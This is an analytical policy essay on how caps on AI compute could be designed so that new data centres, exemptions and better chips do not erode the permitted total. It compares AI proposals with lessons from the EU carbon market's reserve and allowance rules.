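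How quickly the percentages could change depends on who sets them. If Congress wrote them into a statute, tightening them would take another statute, while the permitted amount would grow without a vote. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 56 Democrats in the new Senate and 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump strongly opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. An agency with power to change the percentages could tighten or loosen them faster. AI Futures Project wants the option of loosening them so that the United States could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead.

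The authors themselves have doubts about constant shares, because most of the resulting delay comes while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have the delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. They prefer a ceiling on risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as assessed by several outside organisations. Under such a ceiling, a company would gain no extra allowance by building a new data centre. If using the data centre raised the assessed risk above the ceiling, the company would have to make something else safer. But this system replaces counting compute with judging risk, and the authors expect companies to press assessors for lower estimates.

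Another of their options is to let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months ago. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to such a delay or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay helps more in the long term. New chips don't change the length of the delay, but they let a company run more copies of the old model.

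### A fixed amount of research compute

A contrasting proposal, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, starts with a hard cap on total research compute inside AI companies. If the cap covers the whole industry, new data centres can serve customers without changing the permitted total. If each company has its own cap, every new company raises the permitted total. Ten companies capped at 5 units each can use 50 units between them, and an eleventh raises that to 55.

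How much the choice between a fixed amount and a share affects AI progress depends on how much research compute matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of software progress:

speed ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to keep pace with its more productive researchers, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. He concludes that the evidence favours limits on research compute.

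The table applies the formula to a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%, with labour held constant and capacity growing 2.5-fold each year. A speed of 1 is the speed just before the cap.

| Years after the cap begins | No cap | 15% share cap | Fixed at the starting 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
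| 3 | 3.44 | 1.79 | 0.52 |

Under the share cap, research always runs at about half the speed it would have without a cap, but it keeps accelerating. Only a cap at a fixed amount stops the acceleration, and only if labour stays constant. That is doubtful if AI systems do more of the work each year and become more efficient to run.

### Tradable allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want AI companies to compute more efficiently, mainly to cut emissions and help smaller firms compete. Their scheme covers only the running of finished models, because they fear that a limit on all computation would damage research. Each company would get free allowances, measured in units of power, and could save or sell any it didn't use:

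allowances = operations × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power an operation should need. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to reward a company or lower it to penalize one.

The scheme does not fix the total number of allowances. A new company that performs 50 units of computation gets allowances for 50, and no existing company loses any, much as in China's carbon market. Bornstein and Bedi's formula therefore has the same weakness they point out in credit programmes, where each new company can earn credits and total emissions can rise.

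A stricter benchmark doesn't limit computation either, as long as companies keep up with it. The number of operations a company may perform equals its allowances divided by the power it uses per operation. If that power matches the benchmark and the assistance factor is 1, the company may perform exactly as many operations as the formula credited it with.

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less under the scheme. In their model, a company performing x operations has a model error of 1/xᵏ and pays a for each operation. The number that suits it best is

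x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Adding an allowance price of b per operation changes a to a + b, which makes x smaller. The proof, however, treats the company's allowances as a fixed number, while the allocation formula makes them grow with its operations. If each extra operation earns allowances covering a fraction φ of what it uses, its real cost is only a + b(1 − φ), and

x = (k/(a + b(1 − φ)))^(1/(k+1))

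With k at 1 and both prices at 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme and 7.1 if its allowances are fixed. If extra operations earn 90% of the allowances they use, it performs 9.5. If they earn 100%, it performs 10 again, and a company 10% better than the benchmark performs 10.5. These figures ignore the delay before new allowances arrive, which would restore some of the incentive to cut back.

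A rising total isn't necessarily a failure by the scheme's own standard, since the scheme would still reward companies for using less power per operation. But it would be a poor model for a safety cap, which would require the regulator to set a total first and then scale everyone's allowances down to fit it.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposed in February 2026 that permits should be weighted by risk. Dangerous uses of compute would then need more permits than harmless ones:

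permits needed = the sum of (risk weight × compute) over all uses

Suppose the cap is 100 permits and the riskiest work has a weight of 1. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

| How companies use the 100 permits | Risky compute | Low-risk compute | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on risky work | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Half on work with a weight of 0.2 | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| The same, after the weight falls to 0.1 | 50 | 500 | 550 |

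The number of permits never changes, but total compute rises more than fivefold. The regulator may want this. A new data centre that only translates documents should perhaps need very few permits, and requiring the full number would waste most of the cap's political support on restricting harmless work.

Whoever sets the weights also controls the cap. A regulator under pressure to make room for a new data centre could lower the weight of the work done there and still truthfully say that it had issued no new permits. Setting a weight too low by mistake would also let risk exceed the cap. If the low-risk work in the second row really deserved a weight of 0.4, companies would be running 150 units of risk under a cap of 100. The mistake might be hard to correct once companies had built data centres that relied on the low weight.

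Larsen and Dean's classification is a simple case of the same idea, with a weight of 1 for capabilities work and 0 for everything else. Getting a job reclassified as non-capabilities work takes its weight from 1 to 0, so companies gain far more from that than they would from a small change in weight.

### Smaller training runs in monitored sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and set a lower limit for further training of existing models. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them at declared sites that inspectors monitor.

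At full speed on 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, and considerably longer in practice. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be unlikely to finish a forbidden run before chips or algorithms improved.

Like other limits on single runs, this one doesn't rise when new chips are added. The draft agreement wouldn't fix the total number of chips, but it would have inspectors track new ones from the factory to a declared site. It also restricts research into better algorithms, which would make each legal run more powerful.

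An international body set up under the agreement could revise the thresholds without a new treaty, with member governments overseeing its technical staff. It would probably lower them. If algorithms still doubled the value of each operation every year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²³ within three years to keep the largest legal run from becoming more capable. The body could also raise the limit, and governments with large idle clusters would have a reason to ask for that.

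### Plan A and the growing stock of chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, goes furthest in letting capacity grow. The two countries would pause progress in AI software just before an intelligence explosion but keep building computing capacity under supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them. The plan would also make all AI research public, which would make secret progress harder and give companies less reason to attempt it.

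Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares adding compute under such an agreement to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. Forethought accepts that the new compute could help researchers make AI safer. But if the agreement collapsed, companies could use all of it for capabilities research and set off a much faster intelligence explosion than the one the agreement had prevented.

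Three years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply capacity by 15.6. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress would then resume at 3.4 times its pre-pause rate if research labour hadn't changed. If AI systems did the research and their numbers grew with capacity, it could resume at up to 15.6 times its pre-pause rate.

The same problem affects every cap that doesn't limit construction, though the jump is smaller if the cap has been rising. The next table assumes 100 units of capacity at the start, three years of the same growth, and companies that would put 64% of their compute into capabilities research once the cap ended.

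| Rule | Research compute just before the cap ends | Just after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 0 | 1,000 | No finite ratio |
| Fixed total of 15 | 15 | 1,000 | 67 times |
| 15, plus 5% of new capacity | 88 | 1,000 | 11 times |
| Share cap of 15% | 234 | 1,000 | 4.3 times |

The best safety argument for allowing some growth is probably that a cap that holds perfectly for three years and then fails produces the most abrupt change. But companies under the share cap would have done far more research by then, so they would start the final sprint with better algorithms.

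AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends. To prevent this, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term that deliberately echoes nuclear deterrence. If either country broke the agreement, the stored chips would be destroyed before they could be used. AI Futures Project considers this less important for a cap within one country, because it expects such a cap to last about a year, which is too short to build up much extra compute.

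Deterrence could plausibly stop one country from cheating while the other stays committed. It's less clear how it would help if both governments lost interest at once, since neither would then want to destroy anything. Deterrence also requires each government to believe that the other would destroy hardware worth trillions of dollars over a violation it might still hope to resolve by negotiation. Building fewer chips would avoid the problem, but would give up the benefits to customers and the safety research that made the plan attractive.

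### The case against caps

Some critics object to any cap, however it treats new capacity. Most often, they worry that an American cap would let China win. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute gives a rough idea of how strict a cap the United States could adopt without falling behind. If the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, a 15% cap leaves 1.35 units for American capabilities research. Chinese companies that put 64% of their compute into such research would have 0.64 units, about half as much. With a 5% cap, the United States would have 0.45 units, less than China.

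In this comparison, a share cap preserves the American lead better than a fixed total. If both countries' capacity grows at the same rate, the two-to-one ratio under the 15% cap lasts indefinitely. With a total fixed at 1.35 units, the lead would disappear in about ten months if China's capacity grew 2.5 times a year. China is short of chips, so its capacity may well grow more slowly, and national totals are a weak guide to which company is ahead. Still, anyone who fears Chinese competition has a good reason to let an American cap rise.

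ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. They would have less to copy if American progress slowed. AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

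Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, objects more to the aim than to the mechanism. The author compares fear of AI improving itself to the climate movement, which in his view moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth and energy use in general. He thinks this fear is leading to policies that treat the ordinary use of AI in AI research as a disease, would ban progress in fields such as biomedicine, and ignore costs to growth and national security. But he supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development, because he thinks handing AI companies over to AI would be a bad idea however useful it was. On this view, who makes the decisions in the laboratory matters to a regulator, and the number of operations is irrelevant.

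Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are open to slowing down but distrust the people who would write the rules. They aren't certain that the benefits outweigh the downsides, especially if governments do it badly, and they worry that a public backlash could lead to broad bans on new data centres. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would first define when automated research becomes dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources towards safety and wider use of existing AI. New data centres could keep opening under that approach, which is part of its appeal to people who want AI to spread.

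Critics of Plan A's chip rules call them an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules resemble American regulation of medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers register and accept inspections without turning the country into a police state. The author guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison fits registration and inspections, but medicine regulation has no equivalent to letting a foreign government switch off chips in the United States.

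An economic model raises a different doubt, about whether taking compute from capabilities research is the best way to improve safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed. The laboratory can then take compute for safety research from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capabilities research, which postpones them.

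In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on and giving it to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research, so a cap on that research would reduce the risk very little further in this model.

The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model's limit on delay rules out the long pause that MIRI wants. But the result casts doubt on proposals such as the 15% cap, which give customers more compute at the expense of research. If Gan is right, reserving a minimum share of all compute for safety research might achieve most of the benefit, and new data centres would automatically add to that research.

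## Design rules that could hold the total

A regulator could stop newcomers from raising a compute cap and still lose control of the total. The baseline might grow with construction, the unit of measurement might not account for better chips, or governments might keep renewing exemptions. Each weakness has a remedy, but the affected companies will object because they would lose something under it.

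### Room for newcomers inside the total

The table compares additive allowances with three rules that hold or lower the total. In this hypothetical case, the cap starts at 100 units, and companies add 20 units of capacity a year for five years and want permission to use all of it for restricted work. The set-aside starts with 10 units, and newcomers have to buy allowances once it is empty.

| Rule | Total in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Left for the original capacity in year 5 | Held by new capacity in year 5 |
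|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive allowances | 120 | 160 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Set-aside, then purchases | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pro rata cut | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Offset ratio of 1.2 | 96 | 88 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Over the five years, additive allowances permit 800 unit-years of use, the two fixed totals permit 500, and the offset rule permits 440.

The set-aside runs out halfway through the first year. After that, newcomers can get everything they want only by buying out every original holder by year five. In practice, the price would rise until many newcomers gave up and used their chips for unrestricted work. This rule is the mildest of the three for existing holders because they lose only the first 10 units without payment.

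A set-aside can fail because it is refilled from outside the cap, but others may also seek the allowances that go unclaimed. In November 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million free allowances for 2026 to 2030. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament agree to increase ETS free allowances*, 28 million of these had gone unallocated because installations hadn't met conditions such as energy audits. To cancel unclaimed allowances, a law has to set the date on which they lapse.

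A pro rata cut, like the one in the American sulphur law, scales every claim down to fit the total. But a company that starts with 20 units has 16.7 after one year and 10 after five, with no compensation, so it can't plan a long project around its allowance. Companies also still gain by building more capacity. If claims follow installed chips, a company that adds 20 units in the first year gets 16.7 units of permission, all of it taken from other holders. And if companies can state their own needs, they will ask for 40 units when they need 20.

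Under the offset rule, newcomers retire 24 units for every 20 they add. By the fifth year only 4 original units remain, so the last newcomers must also retire 20 units from earlier newcomers. The rule should require newcomers to retire allowances rather than chips, because companies scrap chips anyway. Idle allowances are still a loophole. If companies use only 70 of the 100 units, a newcomer can retire 24 idle ones and start using 20, so the permitted total falls to 96 while actual use rises to 90.

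AI hardware is growing much faster than in this example. If 100 units grew 2.5-fold in a year, the offset rule would require newcomers to retire 180 units from a stock of 100. At that rate, none of the three rules can give newcomers most of the permissions they want. The rules determine who gets permission, and nearly all new chips have to do unrestricted work.

### Baselines that building can't raise

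To stop companies from earning allowances by building, the regulator can base allowances on the chips each company had installed by a date before lawmakers announced the cap, so chips installed later earn none. The ozone treaty used a similar cutoff date for unfinished factories. Auctioning every allowance goes further, because allocation then doesn't depend on a company's past.

A fixed date for allocating free allowances quickly becomes unfair in this industry, because at the current growth rate the chips counted on that date would make up only 16% of the stock two years later. As a compromise, a fifth of those allowances could lapse each year and go to auction. Under a cap of 100, companies would bid for 20 units in the first year and for all 100 by the fifth.

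Governments tend to postpone the end of free allowances, though. In July 2026 the Commission proposed continuing them for steel, cement and some other industries until 2038 instead of 2034, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). Such a delay changes who pays but not the total number of allowances, as long as each free allowance replaces one the regulator would have auctioned.

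Corrections to baselines are a less obvious threat to the total. Companies will appeal baselines that are too low but not ones that are too high, so appeals can only raise the total. If a company proves that it should have received 12 units instead of 10, the extra 2 have to come from everyone else to keep the total fixed.

Auctions could let the richest companies buy nearly everything. Limiting how much each company can hold helps, but a company could get around the limit by splitting into several firms. The proposal for a hard cap on research compute, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, raises the same worry about company-level caps and says regulators would have to count related firms together.

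### Better chips and better algorithms

A cap stated in computing power already allows for most of the improvement in chips. Better algorithms need a separate adjustment. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator would calculate:

cap in year t = starting cap ÷ efficiency gain since the start

The gain is hard to measure. If it could be anywhere from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 3 each year, a cap of 100 should fall to between 44 and 11 after two years, and industry and its critics could each defend a number in that range. A default rate would prevent a stalemate from favouring one side. For example, the law could lower the cap by 30% a year unless reviewers published evidence for a different rate. But companies would then have a reason to publish only evidence of slow progress.

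A review clause alone doesn't make a limit stricter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU can update its threshold of 10²⁵ operations but has no automatic formula for doing so. A review cited in the paper recommended raising the threshold tenfold. That may be sensible for a threshold that decides which models get extra duties, since ordinary models keep crossing it. Reviewers of a cap would hear a similar argument, that the industry has outgrown the limit. The law therefore has to specify what they must hold constant.

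### Exceptions

An exception with a stated size and an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, and the ozone treaty's record suggests that this matters. But governments can remove the date. The EU plans to start a second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, in 2028, with its own reserve of allowances. In 2026, negotiators agreed that allowances still in the reserve at the end of 2030 should remain valid "to increase long-term market predictability", according to the Council of the EU text.

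A less demanding rule would have the regulator add every exemption in force to the basic cap, in the same unit, and publish the total whenever it grants a new one. Companies may object that this reveals the size of their projects, so the regulator could combine small exemptions into one figure. The total also has to include any work that the regulator reclassifies as needing no permission.

The regulator could also subtract each year's exemptions from the next year's auction. If it exempted 6 units every year under a cap of 100, the total would be 106 in the first year and 100 in each later year, so the exemptions would add 6 units once rather than 6 units a year. This fails if the reduction owed grows so large that lawmakers cancel it.

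The agency that grants permits meets the applicants and gets blamed when a data centre sits idle, so a second body could certify the total each year and order a pro rata cut if permits exceeded it. Helm, Hepburn and Mash proposed an independent agency for carbon policy for much the same reason governments leave interest rates to central banks. The second body would need its own access to company records, because otherwise it could only check the first agency's arithmetic. It would also have few experts to hire, and many of them have worked for the companies it would oversee.

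Independence weakens democratic control, since unelected officials would be limiting a major industry. It also doesn't guarantee that the total will hold. A legislature that wants a higher total can amend the law or appoint more accommodating people, although it has to do so in public.

### Europe's automatic adjustment

The EU's main carbon market adjusts the supply of allowances by rule, without a new decision each time. Under the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, the European Commission counts the unused allowances in circulation every year. Its *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out what follows from that count.

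| Allowances in circulation | Change over twelve months |
|---|---|
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million for auction |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The excess over 833 million goes into the reserve instead of to auction |
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of the number in circulation goes into the reserve instead of to auction |

About 1,023 million allowances were in circulation at the end of 2025, so 190.5 million will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027.

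At first, the reserve only delayed the release of allowances. A 2018 reform made it also lower the long-run cap by permanently cancelling any allowances it holds above a threshold, currently 400 million. The EU has cancelled 3.2 billion since 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. That is about two years of emissions at the average rate since 2013.

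The Commission includes newcomers' free allowances in its count of allowances in circulation. If a new plant receives 5 allowances and emits 5 tonnes, the count doesn't change. If it emits only 3 tonnes, the other 2 allowances add to the surplus and, with the surplus in its current range, auctions shrink by 2. The rule can therefore correct an overly generous allocation, but it doesn't offset the allowances that newcomers use.

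That limits its value for compute. Companies short of compute would leave few allowances unused, so the rule would rarely withdraw any. The lower threshold, which triggers a release when spare allowances run short, would matter more. A reserve of 10 units that released 2 a year would be empty after five years, and companies would then ask the government to refill it.

Even an automatic rule can be renegotiated. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending cancellation so that the reserve would have more allowances to release when they become scarce after the mid-2030s. National governments wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then cancel only allowances above 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). On 20 October negotiators settled on a threshold of 700 million, effective as soon as the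 change becomes law (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, but the Council still had to formally adopt it, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

On the Commission's figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million allowances at the end of 2026. The old threshold would cancel 247 million of them in January, and the new one would cancel none if it is in force by then. Parliament had first voted for a threshold of 650 million from 1 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*. That would have been a month too late to prevent the cancellation. Allowances that aren't cancelled stay in the reserve for now, but a later shortage could bring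 them back to the market.

Still, the new threshold preserves at most 300 million allowances, less than a tenth of what the EU's automatic rule has already cancelled.

### How a responsive cap can raise emissions

Under an ordinary fixed cap, a separate climate policy doesn't change total emissions. If a government closes a coal plant, other companies use its allowances. If the cap shrinks when companies save allowances, a separate policy can lower the total, but Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, showed that announcing a future cut in demand for allowances can raise it.

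Their basic model has two periods. Companies can save allowances from the first for use in the second, and the regulator reduces the second period's supply by a fraction δ of what they save:

total emissions = supply in both periods − δ × allowances saved

Suppose δ is one half, and the government announces today that it will reduce demand by 30 units in the second period. Companies expect allowances to be worth less later, so they save fewer and use more now. If price changes affect demand equally in both periods, the steps are:

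1. Emissions in the first period rise by 20, and savings fall by 20.
2. The regulator cancels 10 fewer allowances.
3. Emissions in the second period fall by only 10, because the lower price undoes 20 of the 30 units.
4. Total emissions rise by 10.

If the government instead cuts demand by 30 units immediately, companies save more, the regulator cancels more, and total emissions fall by 10.

In Gerlagh and colleagues' simulation of the European market, a one-tonne cut announced and made in 2020 reduced total emissions by 0.97 tonnes. The same cut announced in 2020 for 2048 or later raised them by 0.86 tonnes. These figures don't describe today's market, because the EU has since changed the reserve's rules and the simulation wasn't meant as a forecast. But the problem arises under any cap that responds only to how many allowances companies have saved, if those companies look ahead.

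A compute cap with the same rule could go wrong in the same way. If the government announced that it would ban some kinds of AI research in 2030, companies would have less reason to save allowances and would do more research beforehand. The rule could also help, because companies that expected compute to become more valuable would save more allowances and the regulator would cancel more.

Saving is riskier for compute than for carbon. The climate depends mainly on total emissions over time, whereas a dangerous AI system might need a large amount of compute at once. A company that gets 20 units a year and saves half of them for four years could use 60 in the fifth. A regulator could ban saving to prevent this, but an automatic rule would then have no surplus to respond to.

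Sharp thresholds are also a problem because a large company can try to trigger them. The European rule used to withdraw 24% of the allowances in circulation as soon as they passed 833 million, so one extra allowance could remove about 200 million from auction. Gerlagh and colleagues describe how a company could buy enough allowances to raise the price, which would lead others to use fewer and push the number in circulation past the threshold. Once the rule cut supply, the company could sell at a profit. Just above the threshold, the current rule withdraws only the excess over 833 million, which removes that jump. A compute regulator would have even more reason to avoid sudden steps, because there are only a handful of large AI companies.

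### Price-triggered reserves

Gerlagh and colleagues suggest either cutting the supply of allowances whenever the government announces a policy that will reduce demand, or letting supply depend on the price. An announced fall in future demand lowers today's price, so a price rule reduces supply when the quantity rule would increase it.

Price rules can also increase the supply of allowances. The EU's second carbon market will release more allowances from its reserve if the price exceeds €45 a tonne (in 2020 prices). Negotiators have already doubled the release from 20 million to 40 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve*.

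For compute, the important choice is whether to limit the reserve. Suppose a regulator auctions 90 units and holds back 10, which it will sell if the price passes $6 million per unit. The total can't exceed 100. If the regulator instead promises to sell unlimited units at $6 million each, the cap becomes a tax, and the total is whatever companies will buy at that price.

As AI work becomes more valuable, the price will probably pass any fixed trigger eventually. A finite reserve can give companies some relief in a sudden shortage and give lawmakers time to think, but it can't provide lasting relief in an industry where shortage is normal.

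### A cap that rises on a published schedule

A government could announce from the start that the cap will rise by a certain percentage each year, instead of reacting to events. This wouldn't count as erosion under the test used earlier.

The next table starts with a cap of 20 units and a total capacity of 100, which grows 2.5-fold a year. It assumes that companies would use 60% of capacity for restricted work if there were no cap. The last column divides that amount by the cap to give a rough measure of the pressure on the cap. The ratio starts at 3.

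| Announced yearly rise | Cap after three years | Share of capacity | Uncapped use divided by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.3% | 47 |
| 30% | 44 | 2.8% | 21 |
| 100% | 160 | 10% | 6 |
| 150% | 313 | 20% | 3 |

Raising the cap by 30% a year more than doubles it, but the pressure on it still ends up seven times as high as at the start. Only a share cap, which grows as fast as capacity, keeps the pressure constant.

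Pressure also makes a cap harder to enforce, which is the argument for letting it rise somewhat. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and they gain more by doing so. Letting the cap rise relieves some of that pressure. The essay also suggests that a cap lasting several years might reduce demand for chips enough to slow hardware progress, and the pressure would then build more slowly than in the table.

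Announcing the cap's growth in advance could also lead people to argue about the growth rate instead. Raising the annual rate from 30% to 40% looks like a small concession, but after five years it allows 45% more compute.

Europe's experience with its emissions cap is discouraging. In July 2026, the Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline, more than four years before the new period would begin. Reuters reported pressure from industry and from countries including Italy and Poland. WWF and other analysts expect about 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions, according to Carbon Brief.

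The cap would also loosen more than the proposed rate suggests. The Commission would add 250 million allowances to the cap in return for carbon removed from the air (van Thuyne, 2026, *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System*). With these included, the cap would fall by about 1.2% a year from 2036 to 2040 rather than the stated 1.7%, according to Enerdata. A published path is useful only if it includes every addition to the cap.

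But the old path also had defenders, including Spain, which warned that weakening it would punish industries that had spent money early on cutting emissions. A credible schedule creates such defenders because some companies invest on the assumption that it will hold. Amsterdam's published growth ceiling for data centres was even followed by a tighter limit, though in large part because the power grid was full.

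Announcing the cap's growth rate in advance probably won't stop companies from asking for more, but it weakens their best argument, that nobody could have known how little room there would be. A government could strengthen the rule by making any increase in the rate wait two years while letting cuts take effect at once. Companies then couldn't build data centres in the hope of a quick concession. But investors would bear all the risk of sudden changes, and would want higher returns or build elsewhere.

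The same essay also proposes raising a company's research cap if regulators approve its case that it can handle faster progress safely. If ten companies with 10 units each earned a 10% bonus, the total would rise from 100 to 110. To avoid that, the regulator could issue 90 units at first and reserve the other 10 for bonuses.

### What somebody has to measure

All these rules need a reliable count of chips or operations. If the cap covers only research, somebody also has to separate research from work for customers.

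According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical check. He rates 20 possible tools for checking compute use by how ready they are. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, because they already show which chips a customer rented and for how long. They don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself, or show the total that one customer rents from several providers.

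Power meters can also reveal a large site, but they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations, and no published study gives their false alarm rate. Software that analyzes power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. But the software only separates training from other computing, which is easier than deciding whether a job improves the company's models.

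Meters built into the chips would be the best tool for a cap on use, but they are much less ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Fast growth would help with the second delay. If every new chip had a meter, metered chips would make up 84% of the world's stock after two years at the current growth rate. The other 16% would be all the chips that existed at the start. In the example with 100 units installed and 20 permitted, those old chips are five times the cap, so the regulator couldn't ignore them even though their share was small.

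Some rules need less measurement than others. A regulator can run an auction or a pro rata cut with only its own register of allowances, though it still has to check that companies stay within their allowances. The adjustment for better algorithms needs the most measurement, because it depends on research results that companies keep secret. A regulator could reasonably start with rules that rely on counting chips and add the rest as the tools improve.

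### Fairness without a higher total

Latecomers who find a fixed cap unfair can get more room inside the total, if existing holders give up units for them.

The regulator could exempt companies below a certain size from permits and subtract their expected use from the main cap beforehand. If the cap is 100 units and the regulator expects 40 small firms to use 0.1 units each, it issues 96 units to everyone else. If 60 firms use the exemption, they use 6 units, and the regulator auctions 2 fewer units the next year to offset the excess. Larger newcomers could get a reserved auction or government loans to buy allowances, which would address their lack of money without creating additional allowances.

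Poorer countries object that a baseline from any past date gives them almost nothing, because they own little AI hardware. But giving each of fifty countries one unit on top of a cap of 100 would raise the total by half. A reserve inside the cap would keep the total at 100 and take only a modest share from the other countries. If they give up ten units in proportion to their holdings, a country with 70 units keeps 63.

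Those countries might have data centres for only 2 of the 10 units at first. They could lease the other 8 to companies abroad for $4 million each a year, or $32 million in total. The leases should be short, because companies that depended on them would lobby to keep them. Leasing would also avoid the trouble Australia had with unused water licences, since nobody would be surprised when a country began to use its own units.

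The EU already does something similar. It gives its poorer members extra allowances to auction. Until the end of 2030, the European Commission doesn't count these extra allowances when it calculates each country's share of the allowances withdrawn by the Market Stability Reserve. The other members give up more, so the total withdrawal stays the same.

A country also doesn't need restricted compute to benefit from AI. If a cap covers only research that makes models more capable, a poorer country can build data centres to run existing models without using any allowances. Auction revenue could pay for these data centres, much as the ozone fund helped developing countries switch to new chemicals. A government that wanted to develop its own advanced models would still need a share of the reserve.
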